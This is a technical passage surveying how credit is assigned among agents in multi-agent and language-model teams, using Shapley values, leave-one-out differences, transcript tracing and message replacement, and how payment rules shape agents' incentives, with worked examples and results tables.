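A simple alternative is to credit each agent with the advantage of its own action. If an agent's marginal contributions all average out to this advantage, it is the least noisy signal with that average, and using it requires no division rule. In the two-agent example, agent 1 would get a credit of 5 and agent 2 a credit of −5. This method needs an accurate critic because it averages over everything the other agents might do, while COMA changes only one agent's action.

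CORA already estimates the quantities needed to compare credit methods fairly. A researcher could keep its critics and data fixed and train teams of three or more agents on the shared advantage, each agent's own advantage, COMA's credit, the Shapley value and the least core. If the Shapley value and COMA did equally well, the researcher could choose COMA because it needs far fewer coalition estimates. If the least core did better than the others, the gain would have to come from the way it divides credit.

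## Crediting the members of language-model teams

The critics that train robots and game units learn from huge numbers of similar actions. A StarCraft unit picks from the same short list of moves thousands of times, but a language-model agent writes whole messages and rarely repeats one. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that the usual credit methods from multi-agent reinforcement learning break down for language-model teams.

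These teams are also small, and their runs contain few messages. The workflows that Chen and colleagues tested have between 2 and 10 messages each, so a developer can often credit every message or run every coalition. Each run takes a lot of compute, though. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* that an agent can use anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of tokens on one task. A run usually receives a single score, for the final answer.

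A developer can assign credit to the members of a language-model team by rerunning the team with some members removed or replaced, by reading the transcript of one run to find whose statements led to the answer, or by replacing one message and letting the team continue from there.

### Rerunning the team with other members

ShapleyFlow, a 2025 method that Jiang and colleagues discuss, tests alternative configurations of a workflow and uses the Shapley value to credit its components. Suppose the planning, coding and reviewing steps can each run on either a default model or a stronger one. The scores of the eight possible configurations are enough to compute how much the stronger model adds at each step. A developer who can run all eight can also see from the scores which is best, and needs the credits only to understand why. The components can be anything a developer can switch, including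 a tool or a skill (a stored set of instructions for one kind of job).

Alazraki and colleagues computed Shapley values for four agents that differ only in size, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The agents compete for tasks in an auction:

1. Each agent writes a short plan for the task.
2. Each plan gets a cost, which is the model's price multiplied by the length of the plan. It also gets a value, which combines marks that all four agents give it with a measure of how unpredictable its wording is.
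3. The agent with the lowest cost minus value provisionally wins the task.
4. Any cheaper agent can read winning and losing plans from similar past auctions and submit a better plan.
5. The final winner carries out its plan.

A coalition's score is the performance of the auction when only its members bid and judge the plans. Four agents can form 15 coalitions. The table shows each agent's share of the total credit, with tasks grouped by how long a human expert needs to solve them.

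| Tasks | Auction memory | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, up to 6 seconds | No | 22.0% | 23.9% | 24.1% | 30.0% |
| Web research, up to 6 seconds | Yes | 25.6% | 24.2% | 26.3% | 23.9% |
| Web research, 12.5 to 60 minutes | No | 0.0% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Web research, 12.5 to 60 minutes | Yes | 7.1% | 24.2% | 35.6% | 33.1% |
| Coding, 12.5 to 60 minutes | No | 0.0% | 9.6% | 24.6% | 65.8% |
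| Coding, 12.5 to 60 minutes | Yes | 9.3% | 26.5% | 33.8% | 30.4% |

On the easiest tasks, the agents are nearly interchangeable, so each gets about a quarter of the credit. Each agent's credit is a share of the team's success rate, which for the auction with memory was 91.3% on the easiest research tasks and 16.3% on the hardest. The smallest agent's 25.6% share therefore corresponds to about 23 percentage points of success on the easiest tasks, and its 7.1% share to about 1 point on the hardest.

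Without memory, the largest agent had the highest share in every group, even where the auction chose other agents more often. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the largest agent also helps by judging the others' plans. That may be true, but the Shapley value also counts coalitions where the largest agent works alone or with weak partners, and it would earn a lot of credit there without judging any plans. Letting the largest agent judge plans but not bid would separate the two explanations.

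Working alone, the smallest agent solved about a quarter as many of the hardest research tasks as the largest agent, so it adds something whenever it joins a coalition first. If the scores measure accuracy, its Shapley values of 0 mean that it makes some other coalitions worse, probably by winning auctions for tasks that it then fails. Access to past auctions raised its Shapley values.

The auction solved 67.3% of research tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest agent alone, and cost 42% less per token. On coding tasks, it solved 61.1%, compared with 58.4% for the largest agent, and cost 25% less.

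### SHARP: a leave-one-out difference under Shapley's name

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner and its workers to answer questions using web search and code. All the roles run on one model with different prompts. The planner splits a question into subtasks, and each worker carries out one subtask and reports back. An agent's reward is a weighted sum of three signals:

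- whether the team's final answer was right (weight 0.9)
- the agent's own credit (weight 0.9)
- the share of its tool calls that were valid (weight 0.1)

SHARP stands for "Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy", and the paper prints the Shapley formula. But a worker's credit is

score of the run − score of the same run with this worker masked,

where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. This is a leave-one-out difference. The planner's credit is the average of the workers' credits, counting negative ones as 0, multiplied by a constant. It is not a marginal contribution of any kind, because no run leaves out the planner.

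The results can differ greatly from Shapley values. If two workers find the same fact, both get 0, like the two interchangeable coders earlier. The planner then gets 0 too, though the Shapley value would give it two thirds of the credit. If three workers each find a different fact and the answer needs all three, each gets 1, so the workers receive 3 in total for one right answer. If the answer also needs the planner, the Shapley value would give each of the four agents 1/4.

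In one of the paper's transcripts, the question was what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A browsing worker found the right figure, 92%, but with its report masked, the planner guessed 85% from memory, so the worker's credit was 1. Another transcript shows a "harmful" worker, meaning one with negative credit. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the team lost the point. Because credit is computed from the final score, a wrong answer key can give a worker negative credit for a correct report.

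These are the success rates of teams and single agents that all ran on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. MATPO, the best of the other multi-agent methods, trains the planner and workers on the shared reward.

| Benchmark | Single agent, trained | Planner and workers, untrained | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 45.93 | 38.23 | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 27.97 | 27.53 | 31.65 | 33.70 |
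| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 7.42 | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 30.20 | 32.18 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| **Average** | **27.89** | **26.34** | **30.81** | **32.56** |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 14.05% over multi-agent methods, but that average includes the untrained team. SHARP scored 1.75 points, or 5.7%, higher than MATPO. More than half of this gain comes from MuSiQue, where SHARP's lead of 3.76 points amounts to 7 or 8 of the 200 test questions.

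An ablation on MuSiQue gives more direct evidence that individual credit helped. Accuracy was 47.00% without it, 47.60% when only the planner received it, 48.00% when only the workers did, and 50.76% when all of them received it. The paper does not compare the leave-one-out difference with a real Shapley value, so the gain is evidence for individual credit in general, not for Shapley's rule.

The reruns roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

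After training with SHARP, about 13% of workers had positive credit and 4% had negative credit, so about 83% had zero credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of the work in such teams may be redundant. But a worker also gets zero credit if another worker finds the same fact, or if the team fails with or without that worker, which is common on benchmarks where most answers are wrong.

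### Dividing a member's credit among its messages

An agent may write several messages in a run, some useful and some not. Yang and colleagues propose computing each agent's Shapley value and then dividing it among that agent's messages. Their framework is theoretical, and they leave experiments for later work.

To score a coalition, the developer replays the original transcript up to the first turn of an agent outside the coalition. From then on, the coalition's agents write new messages and the missing agents produce a fixed baseline output, such as an empty message. Reusing the opening saves tokens, but if a missing agent spoke first, the developer has to repeat the whole run.

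A judge, usually another language model, then labels each of the agent's messages +1 if it follows the direction of the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it goes against it, and 0 if it is neutral. For an agent with Shapley value φ and k messages, a message with label s gets

φ × [1/k + λ × (s − average label)].

The constant λ, between 0 and 1/2, controls how much the labels matter. Suppose a coder has a credit of 0.4 and its four messages get the labels +1, +1, 0 and −1, which average 0.25. With λ = 0.25, the messages get 0.175, 0.175, 0.075 and −0.025, which add up to 0.4. If the coder's credit were −0.4, every sign would flip, and the message labeled −1 would earn a reward for going against the coder's harmful direction. Because the messages' credits always add up to the agent's credit, a mistaken label can move credit only among that agent's own messages.

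When the team scores 0, the credits add up to 0, which Yang and colleagues argue offers little guidance. They instead search for the first message that made the run go wrong and train on the contrast between that message and a better one. Later messages that try to repair the error can still count as good.

Credits that add up to 0 can be informative, however. Suppose the planner and coder solve a task as a pair, but the full team fails because the reviewer breaks the program, and every other coalition fails too. The Shapley values are 1/6 for the planner, 1/6 for the coder and −1/3 for the reviewer, so the negative value identifies the reviewer as the cause. The proposed binary search, which repeatedly checks the middle of the remaining transcript and discards half of it, reliably finds the first error only if a run that has gone off track stays off track. If a team makes an error, repairs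 it and then makes another, the search could find the second one instead.

Another claim made for the framework is that copying another agent's work earns almost no credit. As with the duplicate agents considered earlier, this is true of leave-one-out differences but not of Shapley values. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, three agents each produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, and each has a Shapley value of 14/3, or about 4.7.

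### Reading credit from one transcript

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns altogether. Their method, SLIC, needs one finished run and a rubric, a list of points that the final answer should contain with a weight for each. It works as follows:

1. Find the statements in the output that earn points under the rubric.
2. Have a language model trace each of them back through the transcript. A statement can be new, carried over from an earlier message or derived from earlier statements. Each step belongs to the agent that wrote it.
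3. For each scoring statement, list the groups of agents whose steps together are enough to support it. Drop any group that contains a smaller sufficient group.
4. Let a coalition earn a statement's points if it contains at least one of the remaining groups. Compute the interaction weights of this game and split each one equally among the members of its group.

The resulting credits are called semantic Shapley values. In the paper's example, agent A writes a background fact and agent B writes the key evidence. Agent C rewrites B's evidence as a prompt, agent D combines the background fact and the evidence into a summary, and agent E uses B's evidence to write the answer. Only the answer earns points. The model might find two groups that support the answer, one with B and E and the other with B, C and E. The method drops the larger group because it contains the smaller one. B and E each get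 half of the points. A and D get nothing because the answer does not depend on their statements, and C gets nothing because its rewrite was unnecessary.

In a medical example, two independent routes lead to the same diagnosis. Agent A extracts a patient's symptoms and weight from the record. Agent B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and to reduce the dose of a blood thinner. Agent C makes the same diagnosis directly from the record. Agent D writes the prescription from the diagnosis and the dose. The rubric gives 10 points for the diagnosis and 20 for the prescription.

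The diagnosis needs either A and B together or C alone. The group A and B has an interaction weight of 10, C alone has 10, and all three together have −10, because the 10 points can be earned only once. A and B therefore get 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 each, and C gets 10 − 10/3 = 6.67. The prescription needs A, B and D, because only A and B supply the dose, so each of the three gets 6.67.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Prescription | Semantic Shapley value | Leave-one-out difference |
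|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 20 |
| B | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 20 |
| C | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 20 |
| **Total** | **10** | **20** | **30** | **60** |

The last column shows the points this graph would lose without each agent. C's difference is 0 because A and B also reach the diagnosis.

#### How well it matches exhaustive Shapley values

Jiang and colleagues prove that their credits equal the ordinary Shapley values when one score per set of agents is enough to describe the team and everything relevant is visible in the transcript. They test this on 50 medical questions from HealthBench, using three agents that solve separate parts of each question without reading each other's work. The table compares SLIC with exhaustive Shapley values and two other methods, using Kendall's τ for rank correlation and the sum of the absolute differences in credit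 for error.

| Method | Model calls per question | Rank correlation with exhaustive Shapley values | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive Shapley values | 95.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out difference | 54.8 | 0.575 | 15.08 |
| Asking a model to divide the credit directly | 13.7 | 0.479 | 12.90 |
| SLIC | 13.7 | 0.814 | 6.61 |

SLIC used 85.7% fewer calls than the exhaustive method because it analyses one answer instead of seven coalitions. With four agents, the reduction rose to 93.3%, but the rank correlation fell to 0.665.

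The benchmark's conditions were favourable because agents that work independently meet the theorem's assumptions by design, and because the researchers left out rubric items on which the judge's verdict varied between runs. In a sample of 206 items, 22% had a split verdict for at least one coalition. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can recover the scoring logic of a simple team, but not that it can do so when agents build on each other's work.

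Interacting teams have no exhaustive answer to compare with, so Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into one agent's output at a time and checked whether the score fell most for the agents with the most credit. Across four workflows, the average rank correlation between credit and the drop in score was 0.868 for medium and strong errors and 0.612 for weak ones. Each correlation covers only the few agents in one workflow, so swapping two of them in the ranking can change it considerably. The main exceptions were agents that contributed little content but whose failure could bring down the whole system, so a developer looking for weak points should not rely on credit alone.

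#### The model's judgement of what supports what

The calculation in step 4 is exact, so the method's accuracy depends on the graph from step 2. Jiang and colleagues checked 160 links by deleting the supporting statements and having the same agent write its message again. The supported statement appeared in 96% of the messages before the deletion and 2% afterwards. When they rewrote the context without removing content, the rate stayed at 96%. They counted 149 of the 160 links as confirmed.

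This test checks only the links that the model proposed, so it cannot find the ones the model missed. In one HealthBench case, an item gave 7 points for recognising that a patient's ulcers might be leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Agents A and B both named it, but B gave it as a definite diagnosis, and the method missed B's contribution. A got all 7 points when each should have got 3.5. Missing a source is a serious error because the method must find every source to credit redundant agents correctly.

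The graphs also varied widely between models. Four replacement models shared between 6% and 55% of their links with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reference model. Their rankings of the agents were much closer, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, because two models can split the same reasoning into larger or smaller steps and still assign it to the same agent. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the exact credits.

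A transcript also doesn't show what the members would have done in a smaller team. In the three-agent example, the reviewer's Shapley value of 12.5 comes entirely from its contributions to pairs. In a transcript of all three agents, the reviewer approves a program that was already correct, so SLIC would give it 0. If every rubric item has a positive weight, SLIC also cannot give negative credit, even to a reviewer whose comments distract the others.

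### Replacing one message and continuing the run

Chen and colleagues' method, C3, credits a message by comparing it with others the same agent could have written. The developer restores the transcript to the point just before the message, has the agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the run several times from each. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives.

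Suppose a planner writes four plans and the team tries each plan four times.

| Plan | Successes | Average score | Average of the other plans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | +0.17 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The credits add up to 0, as they always do when every alternative gets the same number of continuations. They show which plan to encourage in training, but not whether the team needs a planner. Every alternative includes a real plan, which avoids the shift in credit that deleting a message causes.

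The restored run must match the original in everything that affects the later agents. Chen and colleagues therefore require the transcript to record the results of tool calls, the contents of any memory and the decisions about which agent goes next. Random steps can also be sampled again, which adds noise but no bias. If the coder has already changed a database, restoring the text does not undo the change, and the credits may be wrong.

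#### Noise and the comparison with a critic

For n alternatives and B continuations in total, the variance of a credit is

σ² × n² / [B × (n − 1)],

where σ² is the variance of the final score after a given message. If the team succeeds half the time, σ² is 0.25. With four alternatives and 16 continuations, the variance is 0.083 and the standard error is 0.29, so plan 1's credit of +0.17 could easily be due to chance.

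The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and the noise Chen and colleagues measured in six workflows was within 10% of its prediction. Long chains are still harder to credit. They have more messages, which raises the cost, and in a ten-agent chain the alternatives for the opening message hardly differed in value, which left little basis for ranking them.

Chen and colleagues also compared C3 with a critic, a small language model trained to predict the score that a message would lead to. In the team, a reasoner wrote a plan and an actor solved a mathematics problem. On problems left out of the critic's training, they ranked four alternative plans using 16 fresh continuations of each, then measured how closely each method matched that ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.69 for C3, with 4 continuations per plan, and 0.29 for the critic. A second set of 16 continuations had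 a correlation of only 0.73 with the ranking, so C3 was close to the best achievable score. Training the critic on four times as much data did not close the gap. The critic, however, needed no new runs on the problems it scored.

#### Results in training

The same two-agent team also served as a training test. MAPPO used a critic, and MAGRPO gave every message in a run the same credit, based on how the run compared with others on the same problem. These are the success rates on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, under two limits on the length of a message:

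| Method | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Training tokens at the 2,048 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | not reported | 88.5% | 0 |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 191.9 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0%, before its training collapsed | 213.6 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120.0 million |

Under the shorter limit, C3 beat MAGRPO on MATH500 by 8.28 points (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 9.08) over five training runs per method. The two methods did not differ reliably on the other three benchmarks, two of which the starting model could already nearly solve. Under the longer limit, the lead on MATH500 shrank to half a point, and Chen and colleagues trained only one model per method. The untrained model with 2,048 tokens also did better than any trained model with 512. Much of the 8-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish a solution within a tight limit, a useful but narrower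 skill than collaboration.

C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because it reuses the start of each run. With two plans and four solutions for each, the team writes 10 messages per problem, while eight separate runs take 16.

### Choosing between the three approaches

The three approaches credit different things, so their numbers can differ without any being wrong. The last row of the table shows them applied to the three agents that each give the same perfect 14-point answer.

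| | Rerun with members removed or replaced | Read one transcript | Replace one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives credit | A member, role or model | A member's statements in one run | A single message |
| Question answered | What would the team achieve without this member, or with a substitute? | Whose statements support this answer? | Was this message better than others the agent might have written? |
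| Extra work per task for n agents | 2ⁿ − 2 smaller teams for exact Shapley values, or n for leave-one-out differences | No new runs, but a model must analyse the transcript | Several alternatives for each message, with several continuations of each |
| Credit for three identical perfect answers | 4.7 each (Shapley) or 0 each (leave-one-out) | 4.7 each, if the model notices all three sources | 0 each, if the agents always answer this way |

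C3 compares each agent only with its own usual work, so its zeros do not mean that the agents are useless. When agents sometimes fail, redundancy shrinks the training signal without removing it. Suppose two solvers each find the right answer 60% of the time, independently, and a third agent always recognises a right answer. The team succeeds 84% of the time. A right answer from one solver raises this to 100%, a credit of +0.16, and a wrong answer lowers it to 60%, a credit of −0.24. A solver working alone would get credits of +0.4 and −0.6. Each solver in the team learns from a signal 40% as strong, which noise hides more easily.

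Whether C3 needs fewer messages than running every coalition also depends on the size of the team. For the planner, coder and reviewer, running every coalition once takes 12 messages per task (3 for the single agents, 6 for the pairs and 3 for the full team). Using C3 to credit each message in a run, with four alternatives per message and four continuations of each alternative, takes 60. For ten agents in a chain, running every coalition takes 5,120 messages, while C3 with the same settings takes 760. The transcript method needs only one run for a team of any size, although a longer transcript takes more work to analyse.

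Rerunning is the best choice for deciding which agents should be in a small team or which model should fill a role, because it tests the change the developer is considering. Message replacement is the best choice for training, if the developer can restore a run exactly. Reading a transcript is useful when reruns are impossible, such as after a failure in a live system, or when there are too many runs to repeat.

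A developer can also use a transcript to choose which reruns to do. If the transcript shows no sign that the final answers depend on the reviewer, the developer can run the team without the reviewer on the same tasks, which takes only one extra run per task. These runs will show whether the reviewer was helping in a way the transcript missed, for example because the coder writes more careful programs when it expects a review.

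## Paying agents that choose for themselves

Credit can also determine what agents earn. Several companies may own the agents in a team and expect payment, or a developer may train each agent on its own share of the reward. Either way, an agent can respond to the payment rule by choosing different work, so a rule that divides a given score fairly may lower the score the team achieves. In *Distributed Welfare Games*, Marden and Wierman (2013) therefore design each agent's payoff so that agents pursuing their own payoffs produce a good result together.

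### Two agents and two tasks

Suppose two agents each choose between two tasks, X worth 10 and Y worth 4. A second agent on the same task adds no value, and only the agents that do a task share its payment.

Suppose two agents can each work on X, worth 10, or Y, worth 4, and a second agent on X adds nothing. With Shapley shares, two agents on X earn 5 each. Either would earn only 4 by moving to Y, so both stay and the team scores 10. With leave-one-out payments, two agents on X earn nothing, because the team would still score 10 if either one left. One of them moves to Y and earns 4, the other earns 10 for X, and the team scores 14.

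Leave-one-out payments work here because each agent receives the team's score minus what the others achieve without it. An agent's choice of task does not change the amount subtracted, so it can earn more only by raising the team's score by the same amount. A Shapley share can also grow at a teammate's expense, as when an agent moves from Y to X and gains 1 while the team loses 4. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* pairs the baseline that methods like COMA subtract with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves transfer, a payment from auction theory that charges each bidder for the loss it causes the others.

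The drawback, as in the earlier examples, is that these payments rarely add up to the team's score. If a task worth 10 needs both agents, the developer owes each of them 10, for a total of 20.

### Which rules lead to a stable outcome

An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Some reasonable payment rules have no equilibrium. Suppose a strong coder and a weak coder each choose one of two identical tasks. A task is worth 10 if the strong coder does it, alone or with help, and 2 if the weak coder does it alone. If coders on the same task split its value equally, each earns 5 when they share a task, while the strong coder earns 10 alone and the weak coder earns 2. The weak coder therefore keeps switching to the strong coder's task, and the strong coder then moves to the other task.

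With Shapley shares, the strong coder earns 9 and the weak one 1 when they work together, compared with 10 and 2 when they work apart. So they separate and stay separate, and the team gets a total of 12, the most it can.

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) works out which rules always avoid such cycles. In its model, each agent picks one or more tasks from those open to it, the team's score is the sum of the tasks' scores, and a rule divides each task's score among the agents on it. The paper proves that a rule leads to an equilibrium in every such game only if it is equivalent to a generalised weighted Shapley value.

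A weighted Shapley value splits each group's interaction weight among its members in proportion to fixed agent weights, instead of equally. The generalised version also ranks the agents in tiers, and only the members of the highest tier present in a group share that group's interaction weight.

The theorem allows the Shapley value to be computed from made-up scores instead of the real ones, so it covers leave-one-out payments. For task X, these payments equal the Shapley shares of an imaginary task that scores 10 with one agent and 0 with two. If the payments must add up to the real score, the Shapley value must use the real scores. Anyone who wants both a balanced budget and a guaranteed equilibrium can therefore choose only the agents' weights and tiers.

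All of these rules produce potential games. In the simplest kind, whenever one agent changes its choice, a number called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's payment. If agents switch one at a time, and only when they gain, each switch raises the potential, so they must eventually stop. With leave-one-out payments, the potential is the team's score. With Shapley shares in the two-task example, the potential is 15 when both agents are on X, 14 when they do different tasks and 6 when both are on Y. The agents stop when both are on X, although the team's score is higher when they do different tasks.

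The theorem applies when the designer knows how much each task is worth but not which tasks each agent will be able to choose. A designer who also knows the options can use other rules, as long as they work for that set of options.

### How much the team can lose

The price of anarchy is the team's score in its worst equilibrium divided by the best possible score. In the two-task example, Shapley shares give a price of anarchy of 10/14, or 71%. If Y were worth almost 5, both agents would still stay on X, and the ratio would fall to about 2/3. With ten agents, one task worth 10 and nine others worth just under 1 each, all ten agents would stay on the first task and earn 1 each. The team would score 10, when the best possible score is almost 19.

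Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that leave-one-out payments always make the best outcome an equilibrium, but there can be worse equilibria too. Suppose agent 1 can do task X, worth 10, or task Y, worth 9, and agent 2 can do X or a small task worth 1. If agent 1 is on X and agent 2 is on the small task, the team gets 11. Agent 1 would lose 1 by moving to Y, and agent 2 would earn nothing by joining X, so neither moves. The best arrangement, with agent 1 on Y and agent 2 on X, is worth 19. Shapley shares do better in this example. Agent 2 joins X to earn 5 instead of 1, which cuts agent 1's share to 5, so agent 1 moves to Y to earn 9 and the team gets 19.

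For covering problems, in which a task counts once however many agents do it, *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) reports that payments designed to give the highest guarantee ensure at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score. These payments give each agent about 42% of a task's value when two agents do it, and about 25% when three do. They would not fix the two-task example, because each agent on X would earn 4.2, slightly more than it could earn from Y.

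| Payment rule | Adds up to the score | Always has an equilibrium | Best outcome is always an equilibrium | Guaranteed share of the best score in covering problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Yes | No | No | Same as Shapley |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | 67% for two agents, 53% for ten |
| Leave-one-out difference | No | Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Payments designed for the guarantee | No | Yes, in covering problems | No | 63% for any number |

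An equal split matches the Shapley value in the last column because the agents on a covering task are interchangeable. The percentages are worst cases. A developer with a few agents and known tasks can list the equilibria under each rule and choose the rule that works best for that team.

### Paying from the team's total output

In the two-task example, the developer can see who did what. In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams in which only the total output is visible and each member bears the cost of its own effort. He proved that no rule that shares out exactly the whole output can make the best level of effort an equilibrium. Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) fill in the details of the proof.

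Suppose each unit of an agent's effort adds 10 to the output, and an effort of a costs the agent a²/2. The net gain is highest when each agent's effort is 10, because any further effort costs more than it adds. Two agents then produce 200 at a total cost of 100, a net gain of 100. If they split the output equally, each receives only 5 of the 10 that a unit of effort adds, so each stops at an effort of 5. Together they produce 100 at a total cost of 25, a net gain of 75. Ten agents splitting equally would each stop at an effort of 1 and together achieve 19% of the possible net gain.

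No rule that pays out the whole output can fix this. When two agents work at the best effort level, one that works slightly less and lowers the output by 1 saves about 1 in effort. To deter this, the rule must cut that agent's pay by at least 1. Since nobody can tell who worked less, the rule must cut both agents' pay by at least 1, or 2 in total. But the output has fallen by only 1, so total pay can fall by only 1.

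The proof assumes that output rises smoothly with effort and that agents value money in proportion to its amount. The theorem applies most directly when several companies supply agents to a joint project, pay for their own computing, and receive shares of the final result. It does not apply when a developer pays for all the computing, because the agents then have no costs of their own to reduce.

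#### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to measure each agent's contribution. In the example, each agent's leave-one-out difference and Shapley value both equal 10 times its effort. Paying each agent that amount makes an effort of 10 worthwhile, and the payments add up to the output. This works because the agents' contributions add together. If nothing gets done unless both agents take part, the Shapley value gives each agent half the output, however carefully the developer measures the coalitions, and both again work too little.

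Another way is to stop paying out the whole output. Border describes a bonus that each agent gets only if the output reaches the best level. In the example, a bonus of 60 for reaching 200 works because the effort costs each agent 50 and working any less forfeits the bonus. The team then receives 120 of the 200, and the rest goes to somebody outside it. But both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because reaching the target alone would cost an agent 200 in effort. The scheme would also be harsh on language-model teams, because their results vary from run to run and every agent would lose its bonus on an unlucky run.

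*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) finds that schemes that hold back part of the output do not generally produce the best effort when agents dislike risk. But risk aversion can also help, because it makes a "massacre" contract more effective. This contract punishes every agent except one when output is low, and it can produce the best effort under a wider range of conditions than any other contract that pays out the whole output.

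*How to share it out* (2017) derives a rule that pays out a team's whole output and still produces the best effort. The rule requires only a ranking of the members' efforts that they can write into their contract. The shares depend on how precise the ranking is.

### Credit for building on other people's work

Agents also choose how to do a task. A coding agent can build on another agent's library or write its own version, and the payment rule affects which it prefers. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that no rule satisfying three fairness conditions always leads the agent to choose the option best for everyone.

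In their model, a creator picks one of several ways to produce a result. For each way, a characteristic function gives the value that each group of contributors accounts for, and adding contributors never lowers it. The credit rule may consider the ways that the creator did not choose. Credits cannot be negative, and the rule must satisfy three axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the full value of the way that the creator chose.
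- Nullity: a contributor that adds nothing to any of the possible ways gets nothing.
- Submodularity: take two games, and build a third from the higher of the two scores for each coalition and a fourth from the lower. Nobody's credits in the third and fourth games may add up to more than their credits in the first two.

The Shapley value is additive, and additivity implies submodularity, so the theorem covers it. A rule is incentive compatible if, whenever the creator contributes something to at least one option, the options that earn the creator the most credit are among the most valuable ones.

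As a counterexample, suppose the creator can either reuse the library, for a result worth 100 due entirely to the library's author, or write a new version, for a result worth 1 due entirely to the creator. A rule based only on the chosen option gives the creator 0 for reuse and 1 for the new version, so the creator writes the new version and the team loses 99. The loss approaches the full 100 as the new version's value approaches 0.

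The axioms prevent the rule from rewarding the creator for having turned down the worse option. The proof splits the game into two parts, one with the scores of the chosen option and the other with the scores of the rejected ones. The second part is worth 0 under the chosen option, so efficiency gives everyone a credit of 0 for it. By submodularity, each contributor's credit in the whole game is then at most its credit for the chosen option alone. Both sets of credits add up to the same total, so they must be equal, and the rejected options cannot affect anyone's credit.

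The example is extreme because the creator gets no credit for a result that it chose and delivered. If reuse needs both the creator and the library's author, the Shapley value gives the creator 50, and it will reuse the library. But the problem returns if the new version is worth 60, because the creator would earn 60 by writing it and only 50 by reusing the library, even though reuse is worth 100. Leave-one-out payments solve this milder case because they give the creator 100 for reuse. They fail in the extreme case because the creator's choice changes the amount that the rule subtracts, which is what the others would achieve without the creator. That amount is 100 if the creator chose reuse and 0 if it chose to write a new version.

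Doron-Arad and Mossel show that dropping submodularity removes the conflict. Their alternative divides the value equally among everyone who contributes to at least one of the possible options. In the extreme example, the creator gets 50 for reusing the library and 0.5 for making a new version, so it chooses reuse. They compare this to scientists citing earlier work without giving each source a numerical weight.

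The rule has drawbacks. The library's author gets half the credit for a new version that doesn't use the library, and someone who fixed one typo gets as much as the main author. Another rule, which gives larger shares to contributors who can achieve more by themselves, also satisfies efficiency, nullity and incentive compatibility. Adding the symmetry axiom to efficiency, additivity and nullity leaves only the Shapley value of the chosen option, which is not incentive compatible.

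### Copies and false names

Dividing payment equally among contributors also gives owners an incentive to enter extra contributors, and so does the Shapley value. Suppose two interchangeable agents have different owners, and either agent alone is enough to solve 60 tasks. Under the Shapley value, each owner receives 30. If one owner enters a copy of its agent, each of the three agents receives 20. That owner's total rises to 40 and the other's falls to 20, although the team solves no more tasks.

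Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, call a rule replication robust if owners never gain by entering copies of their agents. They study games with diminishing returns, where an agent adds no more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, and a copy adds nothing if the original is already in the coalition. They prove that the Shapley value is not replication robust in these games, and they give an exact condition for which semivalues, the family that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values, are robust.

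Owners can also gain by splitting an agent into parts. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under several identities, whether these are copies or parts. Suppose a result worth 60 needs planning, coding and reviewing. One owner's agent plans and codes, and another's reviews. The first owner could split its agent into a planner and a coder. The table shows that owner's total payment in this case and in the copying example.

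| What the owner enters | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Either owner's agent is enough* | | | |
| One agent | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| The agent and one copy | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| The agent and two copies | 45 | 22.5 | 0 |
| *The result needs both owners* | | | |
| One agent that plans and codes | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A planner and a coder | 40 | 30 | 120 |

The Banzhaf value gives the owner the same total credit for one identity as for two. This follows from an axiom Han and colleagues call 2-efficiency, which requires two players' credits to add up to the credit they would get as one merged player.

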